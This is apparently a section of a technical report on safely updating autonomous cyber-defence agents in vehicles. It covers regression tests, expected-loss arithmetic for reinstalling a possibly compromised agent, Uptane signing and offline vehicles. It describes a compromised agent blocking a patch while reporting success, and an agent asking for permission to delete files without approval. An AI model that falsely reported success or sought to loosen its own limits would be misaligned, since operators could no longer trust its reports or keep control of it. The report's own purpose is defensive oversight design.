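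The limits don't show whether the agent still defends the vehicle well. To check this, the team could repeat a fixed set of tests after a certain number of learned changes, and stop the agent from learning further if it fails. The team should check the results of individual cases as well as the totals. Suppose an old model handles 180 of 200 recorded incidents correctly and its replacement handles 190. The new model is better overall, but it may avoid 16 of the old model's mistakes and make six new ones. If one of the six would have left the vehicle without brakes, the team should not install the new model yet.

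An update also makes the agent's track record less useful as evidence. Adding a malware entry leaves most of the record relevant, but replacing the language model leaves very little of it relevant, even if the product keeps its name and interface. Staged rollouts are also less informative when agents have learned different things, because an update that works well on 20 of 1,000 agents is then less certain to work on the other 980.

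### A fix for an agent that may be compromised

In an earlier example, an agent passed attestation but failed a planted test, which left a 7% chance that an enemy controlled it. Suppose the team now has a patch for the weakness the enemy may have used. If the agent installs its own updates, malware controlling it could block the patch and report success.

The team should therefore reinstall the agent without relying on the old agent's help. At start-up, a component that malware can't rewrite could load a trusted image from storage that the running system can't change, or from a signed package. Attestation would then confirm the result. The image has to include the repair, or the enemy could get back in the same way. It should leave out anything the old agent learned after the suspected compromise. If there is time, the team should save the old agent's log and memory as evidence before wiping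 anything.

Whether to reinstall the agent depends on the expected harm of each option. If leaving a compromised agent in place does 1,000 units of harm, and reinstalling does 20 through downtime and lost knowledge, reinstalling is worthwhile when the chance of compromise is above 2%. At a 7% chance, the expected loss from leaving the agent in place is 70 units, so reinstalling is the better choice. At 0.6%, the expected loss is only 6 units, and an ordinary update is enough.

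Sending the repair also carries a risk if the agent is compromised. Uptane says an attacker may aim to compare two versions of the software to find the weakness that was repaired. An enemy inside one agent could read the repair and use what it reveals against vehicles that haven't received it. Encrypting the package helps only if malware can't obtain the key from the agent. If many vehicles have the same weakness, the team may need to update the healthy ones quickly before it updates the suspect one.

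### An update that the agent requests

An agent may ask for an update itself. For example, it might report a program that isn't on its list and ask for a newer list. Such requests are useful, and the team can treat them like requests from anyone else. The newer list still has to pass the usual tests, so a dishonest agent gains little by asking for it.

Suppose the agent asks for permission to delete files without approval, saying that waiting for approval let an intruder escape twice last month. The request may be sensible, but malware in control of the agent would have it send the same request, and an agent that has learned to put speed above everything else might send it too. The team should check independent logs to see whether the wait for approval caused the two escapes. A faster way of reaching an operator might solve the problem without giving the agent more power.

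An agent built on a language model might write the new code or rule itself. The team need not reject it for that reason, since the agent may be able to diagnose the fault better than anyone. But the agent should not choose the tests, judge the results or sign the manifest, and a reviewer should examine the actual change instead of the agent's summary. The more a proposed update would loosen the agent's limits, the more evidence the team should demand from sources other than the agent.

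### A vehicle within reach once a month

If operators can reach a vehicle only once a month, the expected losses from waiting and from a faulty update both rise. With a 3% chance of attack each week, as in the earlier example, the chance over four weeks is about 11.5%, so the expected loss from waiting for the next contact is about 115 units. But a faulty code update could do four times as much harm as before, because nobody can repair it for a month. The expected loss from a fault rises to 5% × 3,200 = 160 units. Adding 2 for interception and 10 for downtime brings the expected loss from updating to 172 units, so waiting is the better choice under the rule.

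Automatic rollback on the vehicle reverses this result. Suppose that rollback works nine times out of ten and limits the harm to 100 units when it does. The average harm from a fault falls from 3,200 units to 410, and the expected loss from faults falls from 160 to about 20. The total expected loss from updating now is then about 32 units, compared with 115 from waiting. The team should therefore make sure that a remote vehicle can recover by itself before sending it any other update. Rollback works only for faults that the vehicle can detect, such as crashes. An update that makes the agent overlook an intruder could go uncorrected until the next contact.

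The link may also be too slow for large updates. At 11 kilobytes an hour, a vehicle could receive a list entry or a new rule during a short contact, but not a new language model. The team can send less data by transmitting only the differences from the installed version, provided it knows exactly which version that is.

A month without contact also complicates the security checks. The manifest has to stay valid for longer than the gap between contacts, say for six weeks, so an enemy who blocks newer updates can pass off an old one as current for that long. The team may also have replaced its signing keys since the last contact, and Uptane lists missed key changes as a problem for vehicles that spend long periods offline. The team should send every key change in order, each signed with the previous keys, so that the vehicle can verify them one by one, starting from the keys it already trusts.

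Large updates may have to wait until technicians can deliver them by hand. Uptane allows delivery on USB drives, but in Kott and colleagues' example, the malware entered the vehicle through maintenance equipment. The vehicle should therefore check the signature, version and hash of an update from a technician's drive as strictly as one that arrives by radio.
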